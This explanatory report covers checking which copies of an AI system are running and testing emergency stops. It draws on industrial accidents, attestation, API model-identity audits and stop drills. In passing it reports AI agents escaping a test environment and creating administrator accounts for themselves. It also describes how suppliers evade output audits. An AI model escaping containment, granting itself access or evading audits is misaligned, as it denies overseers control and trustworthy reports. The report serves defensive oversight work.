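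Investigators also differed on why the pipe buckled. The Chemical Safety Board thinks the crew most likely caused the buckling by closing a pipe ram, which briefly sealed the well but created a large pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe. WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling report says* notes that this differs from other explanations. One alternative is that the weight of equipment above the preventer bent the pipe after the rig lost its grip on it. The Board considers this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because BP and the preventer's manufacturer, Cameron, did not supply the data it needed.

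If the Board is right, one emergency control disabled another. The crew would not have learned this from an accurate list of parts, because the problem came from using two parts in sequence. A stop plan for an AI system can have the same weakness, for example if disabling the login service also locks staff out of the control panel.

The crew had good reason to think the blind shear ram worked, because they had closed it successfully in a pressure test that day. But the test used the low-pressure hydraulic system, so it did not exercise the valve with the wiring fault, which was in the high-pressure system that the deadman used.

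Neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required a test of the deadman. Transocean's handbook called for one before the preventer went into the sea, but the available evidence suggests nobody did it. The Chemical Safety Board found that neither pod could have passed the manufacturer's original acceptance tests. It also warned that the tests introduced after the accident could still miss such faults. One reason is that a single working pod can close the ram, so a crew that checks only whether the ram closes can miss the other pod's failure.

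Records of the preventer's condition also conflicted. An April 2010 assessment stated that all three pods, including a spare, had new batteries. Transocean's internal records suggest that the batteries in one pod were two and a half years old and those in another were a year old. Cameron recommended replacing the batteries at least once a year.

### Making Millstone match its documents

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, relies on a safety analysis report for each plant. The report describes the plant and how it operates, and the operator must keep it up to date. In August 1995, the NRC received a petition to shut down Unit 1 of the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut, over its refuelling practices. Investigators found that the refuelling might not have followed the report.

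NRC inspections then found mismatches across Millstone's three reactors, according to the agency's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (1997). Unit 1 had run its fuel-pool cooling system without the half-inch holes that the design required in a return pipe. Such holes let in air so that the pipe cannot siphon water out of the pool. The operator had left them out of the work instructions for modifications in 1978 and 1988, and discovered the omission only in August 1995. On Unit 2, workers had temporarily modified a tank using ropes and hoists that were not in the approved design.

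The NRC proposed a penalty of $2.1 million and kept all three reactors shut until the operator could show that it had effective programmes. None of the violations had harmed public health or safety. The operator's own audits had identified some of the problems, but managers were slow to act on them, so the audits did not bring the plant and its documents back into agreement.

The NRC had relied on voluntary action for years. In 1992, it recommended that operators assess their design documents. When it proposed in 1993 to ask them to describe these efforts, all but one commenter called the request unnecessary, and the NRC dropped it. After Millstone, it concluded that the voluntary efforts had "not been effective in all cases". The NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) gave operators 120 days to explain, under oath, why they believed their plants matched their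 design requirements. The NRC (1997) reports that it sent this request to all power plant licensees and began special design inspections.

The nuclear industry's method of keeping a plant and its documents consistent has three parts. The first is controlled change, in which staff assess how a proposed change would affect the design and the licence, and update the documents once they have made it. They also have to report changes. Millstone Power Station's *10 CFR 50.59 and Commitment Change Report for 2000* (2001) lists a year of changes for two reactors.

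The second is the walk-down, or inspection on site. Someone who checked only the design documents for Unit 1 would have concluded that the pipe had its holes. The third is reconciliation, in which staff record each difference, decide which side is wrong and correct it. Sometimes the documents change instead of the plant. At Unit 1, the NRC judged that, under certain restrictions, it was safe to remove the whole reactor core during routine refuelling. It amended the licence to allow this and required the operator to update the safety report.

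Before Unit 3 could restart, the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy checked it independently. According to the NRC (1998), the firm examined 15 of 88 important systems in detail, along with their connections to another 51. It also checked the critical features of the 22 systems needed to limit the effects of an accident, and reviewed 11 of the processes staff used to change things such as drawings and procedures. An AI operator could do the same by checking every component involved in stopping the system and a sample of the rest, then examining how staff keep the records current.

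Documentation problems continued. The Day's *NRC finds inadequate documentation in safety inspection at Millstone* (2012) reports that inspectors faulted Unit 3's paperwork on a design weakness in valves that shut off water in an emergency. The NRC agreed with the plant's staff that the valves would still work, and rated the finding at its lowest level of safety significance. The finding suggests that checking has to continue for as long as a plant runs, though one minor finding cannot show how well the new practice worked.

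### How far the comparison with AI holds

Knight Capital is the closest of the three cases to an AI deployment, because its router was software that ran on eight servers and acted faster than staff could follow. But Knight knew about all eight servers, so a command to halt them all would have reached the faulty one. A similar command to the refund assistant's 40 listed copies would miss four.

AI deployments also change much faster than reactors. The NRC could give reactor operators 120 days to reply, but an AI operator's sworn description could be out of date before anyone read it. If a deployment gains undocumented changes 30 times as fast as a reactor, staff have to reconcile it with its documentation 30 times as often to keep the average number of undocumented changes the same. People cannot do that by hand, so software has to do most of the comparing.

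AI models can be copied, which creates a problem that neither the rig nor Millstone had. The well had one blowout preventer, in a known place, but anyone with access to a model's weights can load them on another machine, possibly at another company. A walk-down covers only the places that staff know about and may enter, so it would not find the analyst's copy of the refund assistant on an outside service.

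Unlike machinery, AI agents can also search for ways around controls. The crew's actions may have buckled the drill pipe, but engineers could in principle have calculated that effect beforehand. OpenAI's agents found a new way out of their test environment after staff had closed the known ones, and created administrator accounts for themselves. Reconciliation at a nuclear plant relies on equipment staying as staff left it. That assumption is unsafe for agents that can change their own surroundings, so they should have no access to the inventory or to the tools that check it. That restriction matters less for an assistant that can only request refunds.

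AI systems are easier to inspect than blowout preventers. Recertifying a preventer means taking it apart completely, which can take 90 days or more and generally requires time in dry dock. Much of the Deepwater Horizon's preventer had not been certified since 2000, although the rules required an inspection every three to five years. Even raising a preventer from the seabed to repair a small leak carries risks. Listing the programs on a company's own servers takes minutes and causes no wear, so AI operators have much less excuse for leaving an emergency control unchecked.

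Engineers can also build a replica of an AI deployment, give it a fault and practise stopping it, which was not possible with the Macondo well. But if the inventory lists 40 copies and 44 are running, a replica built from the inventory will have only 40, and stopping them all will look like a complete success. Engineers would have to test the live system to find the other four. They should do some of that testing under heavy load, because Knight's monitoring screen lagged and was inaccurate when trading was busiest.

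Testing can leave a system in the wrong state. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery exercise with test data. One trading desk was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Staff then added a check of the test data to their checklist but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders, as SMARS did ten months later.

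## How can anyone establish what is actually running?

The operator of an AI deployment first has to find the machines it runs on, which engineers call *discovery*. Knight Capital, by contrast, already knew where its eight servers were. Discovery works best from records kept by someone outside the deployment team, because a team that forgot to list a copy of the system will probably forget it again when asked.

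### Finding copies that nobody listed

Four kinds of record would help the company with the refund assistant.

| Record | What it shows | Unlisted copies it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's list of machines | Everything running in the accounts that staff query | The engineer's two, and the one in the test account | Accounts that nobody queries, and other providers |
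| Network logs | Which machines contact the payment service | The engineer's two | Traffic outside the company's network, including the analyst's copy |
| Identity records | Which keys exist and what they open | The analyst's copy, through its unfamiliar key | The number of copies behind a shared key |
| Bills and expense claims | What the company pays for | The copy in the test account, and the service the analyst uses | Free services, and spare room on machines the company already rents |

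Staff could use the payment service's log to trace every copy that requests refunds, but this would miss any copy that only reads customers' data.

Bills are useful because a supplier has a strong incentive to charge for everything it provides. Suppose a company lists 40 copies, each on one rented machine. In a 30-day month, they use 40 × 720 = 28,800 machine-hours. If the bill for all the company's accounts shows 30,960, the extra 2,160 hours equal three more machines running all month. The company would learn that something is missing from its list, though not what or where, and possibly a month late. The bill would not include the analyst's copy, which another supplier charges for.

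Companies that sell access to models keep similar records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of overseeing models in use, drawing on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four suppliers count the tokens (units of text) in each request and can link requests to a customer's account. But customers may have to set up the logs in advance, as they must with Google's logs of access to data. Google's customers can log requests to other companies' models only if they use a regional address, not the global one. Records of region show where a supplier accepted a request, which is not necessarily where a machine answered it.

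### Comparing the inventory with the records

Software can make the comparison continuously, using a pattern that programmers call a *reconciliation loop*:

```
every 5 minutes:
    declared = read the inventory
    observed = list what is running in every account on the account list

    for each component in observed but not in declared:
        alert "running but not listed"
    for each component in declared but not in observed:
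        alert "listed but not found"
    for each component in both:
        if its settings differ from the inventory:
            correct the settings, or alert
```

Many loops leave out the first comparison. They check only the declared components, so they miss any copy that nobody declared. For example, the controller that keeps 40 copies of the refund assistant running does not detect the engineer's two undeclared copies.

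A loop with all three comparisons still depends on the account list. Let R be the set of running components and D the set of declared ones, as before, and let V be the set that the loop can observe. The loop gives no alert about

R − (D ∪ V)

which is everything that is running, undeclared and out of view. The account list is itself a document, and whoever left the test account out of the inventory may well have left it off this list too. The analyst's copy runs on an outside service, so it is in neither D nor V.

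The loop also takes snapshots, so it can miss a component that starts and ends between two of them. A loop that takes a snapshot every five minutes has a one-in-five chance of catching a sub-agent that runs for one minute. Operators can find most of the components it misses by comparing the inventory with a log of every start.

Automatic correction works better for changed settings than for whole components. If the loop deletes an unlisted copy, it also deletes evidence of what the copy did, and customers may have been relying on the copy. For the refund assistant, it would be safer to block the copy's access to payments and keep the machine for inspection.

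### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A copy's label is weak evidence of what the copy contains, because someone can store new weights under an old name. A *hash* is a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same modern hash. A deployment file that gives the checkpoint's hash as well as its name therefore ensures that the machine runs the intended weights, provided that the machine recomputes the hash when it loads the checkpoint and rejects a mismatch.

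Hashes are less useful for finding stray copies of a model, because searching the company's storage for the checkpoint's hash finds only exact duplicates. If an engineer saved the weights in another format, or compressed them to fit on a cheaper machine, the new file has a different hash even though the model behaves nearly the same.

A developer creates a *digital signature* by signing a file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder approved that exact file. The approval dates from the signing and stays valid unless someone withdraws it. Power Peg was genuine Knight software, so it would probably have passed a signature check on the eighth server.

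An *AI bill of materials* lists a system's model and version, the model it derives from, its training datasets, and its software libraries and their licences, often with hashes. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, now have fields for models and datasets. If someone discovers a dangerous fault in a library, the operator can search these lists for every system that uses it. But a bill of materials describes a product, which may run in any number of places. The refund assistant's bill would be the same whether 40 or 44 copies were running, and it would not normally include their credentials.

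### How a machine proves what it loaded

An operator who reads a hash off a machine has to trust that machine's software to report it correctly. Attestation moves part of that trust to the hardware. The details vary between chips, but the process has five steps.

1. While the machine starts, each piece of software computes the hash of the next piece before running it. A protected register combines each hash *h* with the value *m* it already holds: *m*(new) = H(*m*(old), *h*), where H is the hash function. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every piece and on their order.
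2. The verifier, who may be a customer or the operator's own security team, sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
3. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number. It uses a private key that ordinary software on the machine cannot read.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and checks that the random number is the one it sent. Without this fresh challenge, a dishonest operator could replay an answer from last month.
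5. The verifier compares the register's value with a *reference value*, which is the result that the approved software should produce.

The verifier must also know that the machine that signed the answer is the one handling its requests. Otherwise a supplier could run the documented system on one machine, use it to answer challenges, and serve customers from another. Designers prevent this by making the signed statement include the key that encrypts the customer's connection.

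Customers cannot compute the reference value themselves if a model's weights are secret. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, conclude that suppliers would need a way to distribute or verify model hashes, and that the rest of the software would have to be open to inspection. The reference value could come from a safety test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking that the code and weights in a protected part of the processor are the same during evaluation and deployment. This would connect a system card's test results to the model customers use.

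Speed is not a serious obstacle to attested inference. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without its protected mode. Protection cut output by 3 percent with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943 tokens a second, and by 15 percent with one request at a time. Yet according to Ansari, none of the four suppliers offered attested inference through its model API (the interface that customers' programs use) in May 2026, although Google and Amazon sold protected computing as a separate product. Ansari attributes this to the suppliers' product decisions, not to missing technology.

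Even a perfect attestation does not show what a system does after loading or whether the approved software has flaws. The refund assistant may fetch its system prompt from a database after it starts, and the register does not change when someone edits that database. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 was presumably running the software OpenAI had installed, so its attestation would have matched while the agents were using it to reach the internet.

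Signed statements also don't establish how many copies exist. Each covers one machine, so 40 valid statements are equally consistent with 40, 44 or 400 running copies. A company can make the payment service refuse any machine without a valid attestation. This does not show whether unlisted copies exist, but it limits what they can do. The analyst's copy could still run, but it could not pay refunds.

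### Testing a model through its API

Most customers have no access to the hardware. They send text to an API and receive text back, and they may want to know whether the model behind it is the one they ordered. They cannot check this by looking for matching answers, because the same model normally gives different answers to the same question. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as two-sample testing, a standard statistical method for checking whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

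The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the share of positions where the two have the same token or character. It then averages these shares for three kinds of pair and computes

distance = A(reference) + A(API) − 2 × A(cross)

where A(reference) is the average for two answers from the trusted copy, A(API) for two answers from the API, and A(cross) for one from each. If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. Suppose instead that they are 0.24, 0.28 and 0.20, giving a distance of 0.12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the program mixes all the answers together, splits them into two arbitrary groups and recomputes the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits produce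 a distance of 0.12 or more, chance is a poor explanation.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had deliberately altered. They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia, an average of ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The median detection rate was 77.4 percent for models with an added watermark or with *quantisation*, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. The rate was much lower for the mildest quantisation, to 16 bits. When one model was replaced with another, the test detected the change almost every time, though only about 75 percent of the time for some closely related Llama models.

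They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from nine companies in the summer of 2024. The companies said each endpoint served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo were. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and its endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this connection, and its code and a large set of the model answers it analyzed are public.

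The figure of 11 out of 31 is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the rate of mismatch, but it covers only the model, not the tools, credentials or network rules around it. A deviation doesn't necessarily mean that the provider is running a different model, since one that handles a sampling setting incorrectly would also fail the test.

### What a dishonest supplier can hide

Cai and colleagues examined how a supplier could evade such tests. Asking the model its name is nearly useless, because a hidden instruction can make one company's model give the name of another's. Text classifiers told different models apart with about 98 percent accuracy, but did no better than guessing between a model and its quantised version. A supplier can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

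Mixing is harder to counter. If a supplier sends a share π of requests to a cheaper model, the customer sees

P(observed) = (1 − π) × P(genuine) + π × P(substitute)

When a substitute model handles a share π of requests, the measurable difference from the genuine model is proportional to π, so an auditor needs roughly 1/π² times as many answers as for a complete swap. If the substitute handles 20 percent of requests, the auditor needs about 25 times as many. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the two-sample test did no better than chance at that level.

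An operator can also create a mixture by mistake. If four of the refund assistant's 44 copies were running an old checkpoint, π would be 1/11, and a test from outside would need about 121 times as many answers as it would if all 44 were. The operator could avoid this problem by testing each copy separately, but only for the copies it knows about.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to people who cannot buy it directly. The study identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a check of the model's identity, and three more gave suspicious results. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 84 percent of the time, compared with about 37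 percent for the resellers' versions.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tested models using much shorter answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, models give some numbers more often than others, and which numbers they favour differs from model to model. Bruckner put ten such questions, in four languages, to 165 models on the marketplace OpenRouter for $34.44. He could compare two providers offering the same model in 34 cases, and in ten of them the answers differed by more than expected from one model.

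| Audit | What it compared | Deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 commercial endpoints with Meta's weights | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 unofficial endpoints with the official ones | 11 (46%), plus 3 suspicious |
| Bruckner | 34 pairs of providers with each other | 10 (29%) |

The percentages don't confirm one another, though they look similar. Zhang and colleagues deliberately studied a disreputable part of the market, where individuals without a clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Bruckner's comparison shows that two providers differ, but not which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues stress that a failed check does not reveal the cause or anyone's intentions, and that a pass applies only to the period of the test.

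Bruckner's full test wrongly flags 7.3 percent of endpoints that serve the correct model and misses 7.3 percent of those that serve the wrong one. If 5 of every 100 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test flags about 4.6 of them and about 6.9 of the other 95, so 60 percent of its alarms are false. An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a supplier, but weak grounds for an accusation.

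Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced an audit to 250 requests spread over five multiple-choice questions, costing less than five cents in total. Their test detected most cases in which one of 16 models was replaced entirely by another. It also raised alarms, to a degree that varied between models, when the model was the same but someone had changed its settings. These alarms are a nuisance for a customer who suspects fraud, but partly useful to an operator checking whether the documented configuration is running, since that configuration includes the system prompt. The test cannot show which part of the configuration changed.

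A company could run the five-cent test on its supplier every day for less than $20 a year. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, though, it would get about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. A stricter threshold or a second test after each alarm would make more sense.

### Recomputing the answers

An auditor who has the weights can check individual answers. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses random numbers to choose among the high-scoring ones. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the supplier use a known *seed*, the starting value that determines those random numbers. The auditor runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and compares each token with the one that copy would have chosen.

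Over 98 percent of tokens match the trusted copy's exactly. The rest differ because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the method measures how strongly the trusted copy preferred its own token to the supplier's. A near tie is probably harmless, but a large gap suggests a different model or a fault. The method detected quantisation to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It was less reliable at detecting a small change in randomness when the supplier and the auditor used different chips.

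Customers of models with public weights can already use a version of this check by turning randomness off and recomputing the answers. For models with secret weights, only the developer and people it trusts can run the check. They may also be the most useful people to run it, because large developers serve one model through several cloud companies. Karvonen and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 compiler fault as an example of why such checks matter.

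A related method has the supplier send compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can detect 4-bit quantisation from only two tokens, but it doesn't prove that the correct model generated the text. A supplier could produce the text by any means, then run it through the correct model and send a genuine record.

*Zero-knowledge proofs* would remove the need to trust either the supplier or the chip. The supplier produces a mathematical proof that a particular model computed an answer, and the customer can check it without seeing the weights. For now, producing these proofs takes too long to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts the time at minutes per query, which is still too slow for a conversation, and proposes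 a lighter scheme.

### Correctness and completeness

All these methods examine a copy that the auditor can already reach. They provide evidence of *correctness*, meaning that this copy is as documented. Stopping the system also depends on *completeness*, meaning that there are no other copies. Nuclear inspectors use the same two words when they assess a state's declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI, where inspectors would have to verify that declared uses of computing power are what they seem and, separately, that there are no undeclared uses.

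An operator can check whether the listed copies are correct by sampling them. If one listed copy in ten is wrong, a random sample of 29 from a long list will include at least one wrong copy 95 percent of the time, because 0.9 to the power of 29 is about 0.05. Sampling from the list can't detect copies that are not on it. In July 2026, OpenAI could have verified every checkpoint on its list and still missed the one it found late.

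Evidence of completeness has to begin with a total that does not come from the list. The auditor subtracts everything the operator can account for and examines the remainder:

unexplained use = (chips × hours) − declared use

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and lets inspectors verify the entries, for instance by re-running some of the work. It then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. The total number of chip-hours available is worked out by counting the chips. They prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make chips and a hidden building may be hard to detect.

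The two papers are mainly about governments that might conceal large projects from each other. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Finding one forgotten copy of a model is a different task, because a copy can run on very few chips. A centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 99 percent of them, 7,200 remain unexplained. That is far too few for a large training run, but enough to run ten copies of a one-chip model all month, or one copy of a model that needs eight chips.

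Power use offers a second total. Baker and colleagues propose metering data centres and comparing the readings with the power that the declared work should need. Researchers cannot yet predict that figure accurately. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could identify the type of work if a government were trying to disguise it. Meters would also be bad at finding nearly idle copies of a model, such as the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked, because a chip running a model that receives few requests uses little more power than an unused chip.

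The contents of a chip's memory are better evidence, since a loaded model fills many gigabytes whether or not anyone is using it. One design that Scher and Thiergart discuss adds a secure processor that compares a chip's memory with the declared work. An operator can run a simpler check on its own machines by listing every chip whose memory is in use and finding out what it holds. This check covers all the chips the operator controls, including those that no AI team claims to use.

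Devices placed between chips could copy the network traffic and compare it with the declared work, though Baker and colleagues list both the devices and the analysis as unfinished research. Limits on outgoing data could also keep the weights from leaving. For example, if the refund assistant sends out 40 kilobytes of replies a second and the firewall caps outgoing data at twice that rate, copying out a one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 145 days. Scher and Thiergart consider it promising to keep weights inside a highly secure data centre and monitor the building closely, because it is otherwise so difficult to know about every copy. This approach comes too late for a model whose weights are already public, since anyone may be running it.

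People may notice what instruments miss. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowing and staff interviews among their six layers of verification. They consider both relatively simple and based on precedent, but are uncertain how effective they would be. A company questioning its own staff has an easier task than an inspector in a hostile country. The analyst was not trying to deceive anyone and would probably mention the extra copy if the company asked all staff about unofficial AI tools and promised not to punish those who reported using them.

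### The methods compared

Whether a method is mature enough depends on who might try to defeat it. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms have commercial technology behind them, but judged none adequate against a supplier with the resources of a state. These ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater gave the same rating or one a single step away for five of the seven he checked. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research advances, a determined government could circumvent the methods built into or attached to chips. An operator checking its own deployment mostly has to guard against forgetfulness, so simple methods are more useful there, unless its agents can tamper with the records.

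| Method | What it proves | What it misses | Access needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation with cloud, network, identity and billing records | Which components in view differ from the inventory | Undeclared components out of view | Operator's accounts and invoices | In routine use |
| Hashes and signatures | A file is unchanged, and who approved it | Converted copies, old but valid versions | The file and a trusted hash or key | Routine for software, newer for models |
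| AI bill of materials | Nothing by itself; it records what a product should contain | Number of copies, credentials, later changes | Developer's build records | Formats exist |
| Attestation | What one machine loaded | Later behaviour, other machines | Suitable chips and a reference value | On sale, but rare in model APIs |
| Two-sample test of outputs | Answers differ from a reference model's | Cause of a difference, small mixtures, extra copies | API and a trusted reference | Cheap, with public code |
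| Recomputing answers with a known seed | Sampled answers fit the declared model and settings | Answers outside the sample, extra copies | Weights, and normally the seed | Open-source tool |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A given model computed a given answer | Extra copies | Supplier's cooperation | Too slow for large models |
| Compute and power accounting | Little room for large undeclared work | Single or idle copies, chips nobody counted | Data centre, meters, work records | Simple checks possible now, robust ones need research |
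| Network monitoring between chips | Traffic fits the declared work | Work on chips without a monitor | Physical access to the network | Needs research |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Leads to undeclared copies | What nobody knows or admits | Staff who feel safe to speak | Available now |

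## How can a stop be tested before it is needed?

A stop can fail even when the operator's inventory is perfect, for example because the payment service still accepts a revoked token. A stop drill tests the inventory and the stop path together on a working system. A drill is much safer than waiting for a fault, because any copy of the refund assistant that the stop misses during a drill keeps paying correct refunds.

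US government advice now includes drills. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies (NSA and CISA), is mainly for developers that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists drills and independent outside auditors among its recommendations.

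### A drill on the refund assistant

The planners first choose what to stop and what will count as success. For the refund assistant, they might stop every copy and require that no refund request reach the payment service more than three minutes after the stop order. They also decide when to abandon the drill, such as when 200 customers are waiting to speak to a person.

Next, they set up records that neither the assistant nor its team can edit. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga argues that the log of the system receiving an agent's requests is better evidence than the agent's account of itself, which is only a claim. He also criticises the federal guidance for naming four layers to monitor (model, harness, host and network) but leaving out identities and access tokens. His company sells security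 services, but the criticism applies here because the analyst's copy would first show up as an unfamiliar key at the payment service. Staff should start recording an hour or so before the stop to learn what normal activity looks like.

An idle copy looks the same as a halted one, so the assistant needs requests to handle throughout the drill. Staff can send it requests from invented customers, with refunds going to an account the company owns, and keep sending them after the stop. Once the 40 listed copies have halted, every new request goes to one of the four unlisted copies still running.

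The person who would order a real stop then orders this one, and the engineer on call carries it out with the usual tools. A developer with a special script would be testing a different stop path. The results might look like this:

| Measurement | Source | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed copies halted | Operator's screen | All 40 within 3 minutes | All 40 in 2 minutes |
| Last refund request | Payment service's log | Within 3 minutes | 58 minutes |
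| Keys that still work | Staff try each one | None | 1, belonging to the analyst |
| New copies in the next 24 hours | Cloud provider's list | None | 1, started by a nightly schedule |
| Most customers waiting at once | Call centre | Under 200 | 140 |

If staff had recorded only the first line, they would have called the drill a success. An average would also mislead them. Suppose the analyst's copy ran for 20 minutes before someone blocked its key, and the other three unlisted copies ran for 30, 45 and 58 minutes. The average for all 44 copies would be about five minutes. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, warns against averages that hide occasional dangerous delays. It recommends measuring how long it takes to revoke authority across the whole deployment, and reporting the configuration and workload behind each result.

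To check for restarts, staff have to wait until the time of the next scheduled job has passed and the software that compares the live system with its repository has run. They also try every key and token the assistant held to see whether any still work, including a token that a copy of the assistant obtained just before the stop. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asks organisations how long it would take to replace every credential and when they last did it "for real rather than on paper".

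These checks can interfere with one another. The security company CrowdStrike sells a switch that ends an agent, prevents it from launching again and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. If the network block works, a copy that restarts can't reach the payment service, so the payment log stays empty even though the restart block failed. A buyer should therefore look for restarted copies on the machines, or test the restart block while the network is open.

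Restoring service is part of the drill. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to confirm that monitors, logs, network allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Attestation can show what each restarted machine loaded. The restart can break the stop that staff have just tested. If they give the 40 copies a new credential and the emergency script still revokes the old one, the next stop will leave every token renewable. A second, shorter test of the stop after the restart would reveal this.

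Finally, staff correct the documents. For each discrepancy, they decide whether the record or the system was wrong, as nuclear operators do, and either add the component to the inventory or remove it from the system. They might list the engineer's two copies and shut down the one in the test account. If they add the analyst's copy to the inventory, they also need to give the emergency script a way to revoke that copy's key.

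### Agents that work together

In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire published a proposal for "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and checks that it can no longer reach any system and has ceased all activity. The proposal is for organisations considering AI agents, especially in national security and critical infrastructure. Under it, agents must be tested while they work as a team, because tests of one agent at a time can miss what a group can do. The proposal cites the Hugging Face breach as an example.

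The proposal would give agents no access to systems until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. Taken literally, this is impossible, because nobody can test revoking an agent's access before the agent has any. Early drills would therefore need test accounts with invented data. The emphasis on obedience also seems misplaced, because an agent that ignores the order but has lost all its credentials is far less dangerous than one that agrees to stop but keeps them.

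The case for testing agents as a group is stronger, and it applies even when the agents are not trying to evade a stop. Suppose the company with the refund assistant has two more agents. One reassigns customer requests that have waited too long, and the other answers complaints and can issue vouchers. Each agent stops correctly when staff test it alone. But when staff stop only the refund assistant, requests pile up and are reassigned to the complaints agent, which issues vouchers instead of refunds. The payment service records no refunds, yet the company is still giving money away. A drill would find this only if all three agents were running when the drill began and staff counted vouchers as well as refunds.

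Testing every combination of agents soon becomes impractical. Five kinds of agent can form 26 different groups of two or more, and ten kinds can form 1,013. Agents that share a credential, a queue or a storage area are a sensible place to start, since OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared service. Staff should first stop one agent in a group while the others run, to see whether they take over its work. They should then stop the whole group at once, to see whether the login service and the control server can handle so many commands together.

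### How often to test

Engineers have a simple formula for emergency equipment that can fail silently. Suppose faults occur at a constant rate of λ a year, staff test the equipment every T years, and each test finds any fault, which staff repair at once. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts T/2 before a test finds it. The share of time during which the equipment would not work is therefore about

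λ × T / 2

as long as λT is small. With λ = 0.1, or one fault every ten years on average, yearly tests leave the equipment unavailable 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.4 percent.

Real tests miss some faults, as the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon did. Let c be the share of faults that the regular test can find, and let the rest stay hidden until a complete inspection every Z years. The average becomes

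c × λ × T / 2 + (1 − c) × λ × Z / 2

If monthly tests miss 20 percent of faults and a complete inspection happens every five years, the average chance that the stop fails when needed is 0.3 + 5.0 = 5.3 percent, slightly worse than with one complete test a year. Daily tests of the same kind would barely help, because they would reduce only the 0.3. If the monthly tests found 95 percent of faults instead of 80, the total would fall to about 1.6 percent.

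Both formulas assume that faults arrive with time, as they do when a battery runs down or a valve corrodes. Software mostly keeps working until somebody changes something. (There are exceptions, such as a security certificate that expires.) For a stop that depends on software, it is therefore better to count changes than months. If each change has a probability *p* of breaking the stop, the chance that at least one of *n* changes has broken it is

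1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each change has a 0.1 percent chance (*p*) of breaking the stop, the chance that it is broken after 200 changes is about 18 percent. A company that makes ten changes every working day reaches 200 in four weeks. If it drills once every four weeks, the chance that the stop is broken averages about 9 percent and reaches 18 percent just before each drill. To match the 0.4 percent that monthly tests achieve for slowly ageing equipment, the company would need a drill after about every eight changes, or more than once a day.

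The 0.1 percent figure is invented, and a company would have to estimate its own from past drills. In any case, no company will stop a customer service every day, so the practical answer is to run a small automatic test after each change. A program starts a temporary copy of the assistant, halts it through the real stop path and checks that its token no longer works. If this test catches nine in ten of the changes that break the stop, the chance of a hidden fault after 200 changes falls from 18 percent to 2 percent. The full drill then only has to find the faults that the test misses.

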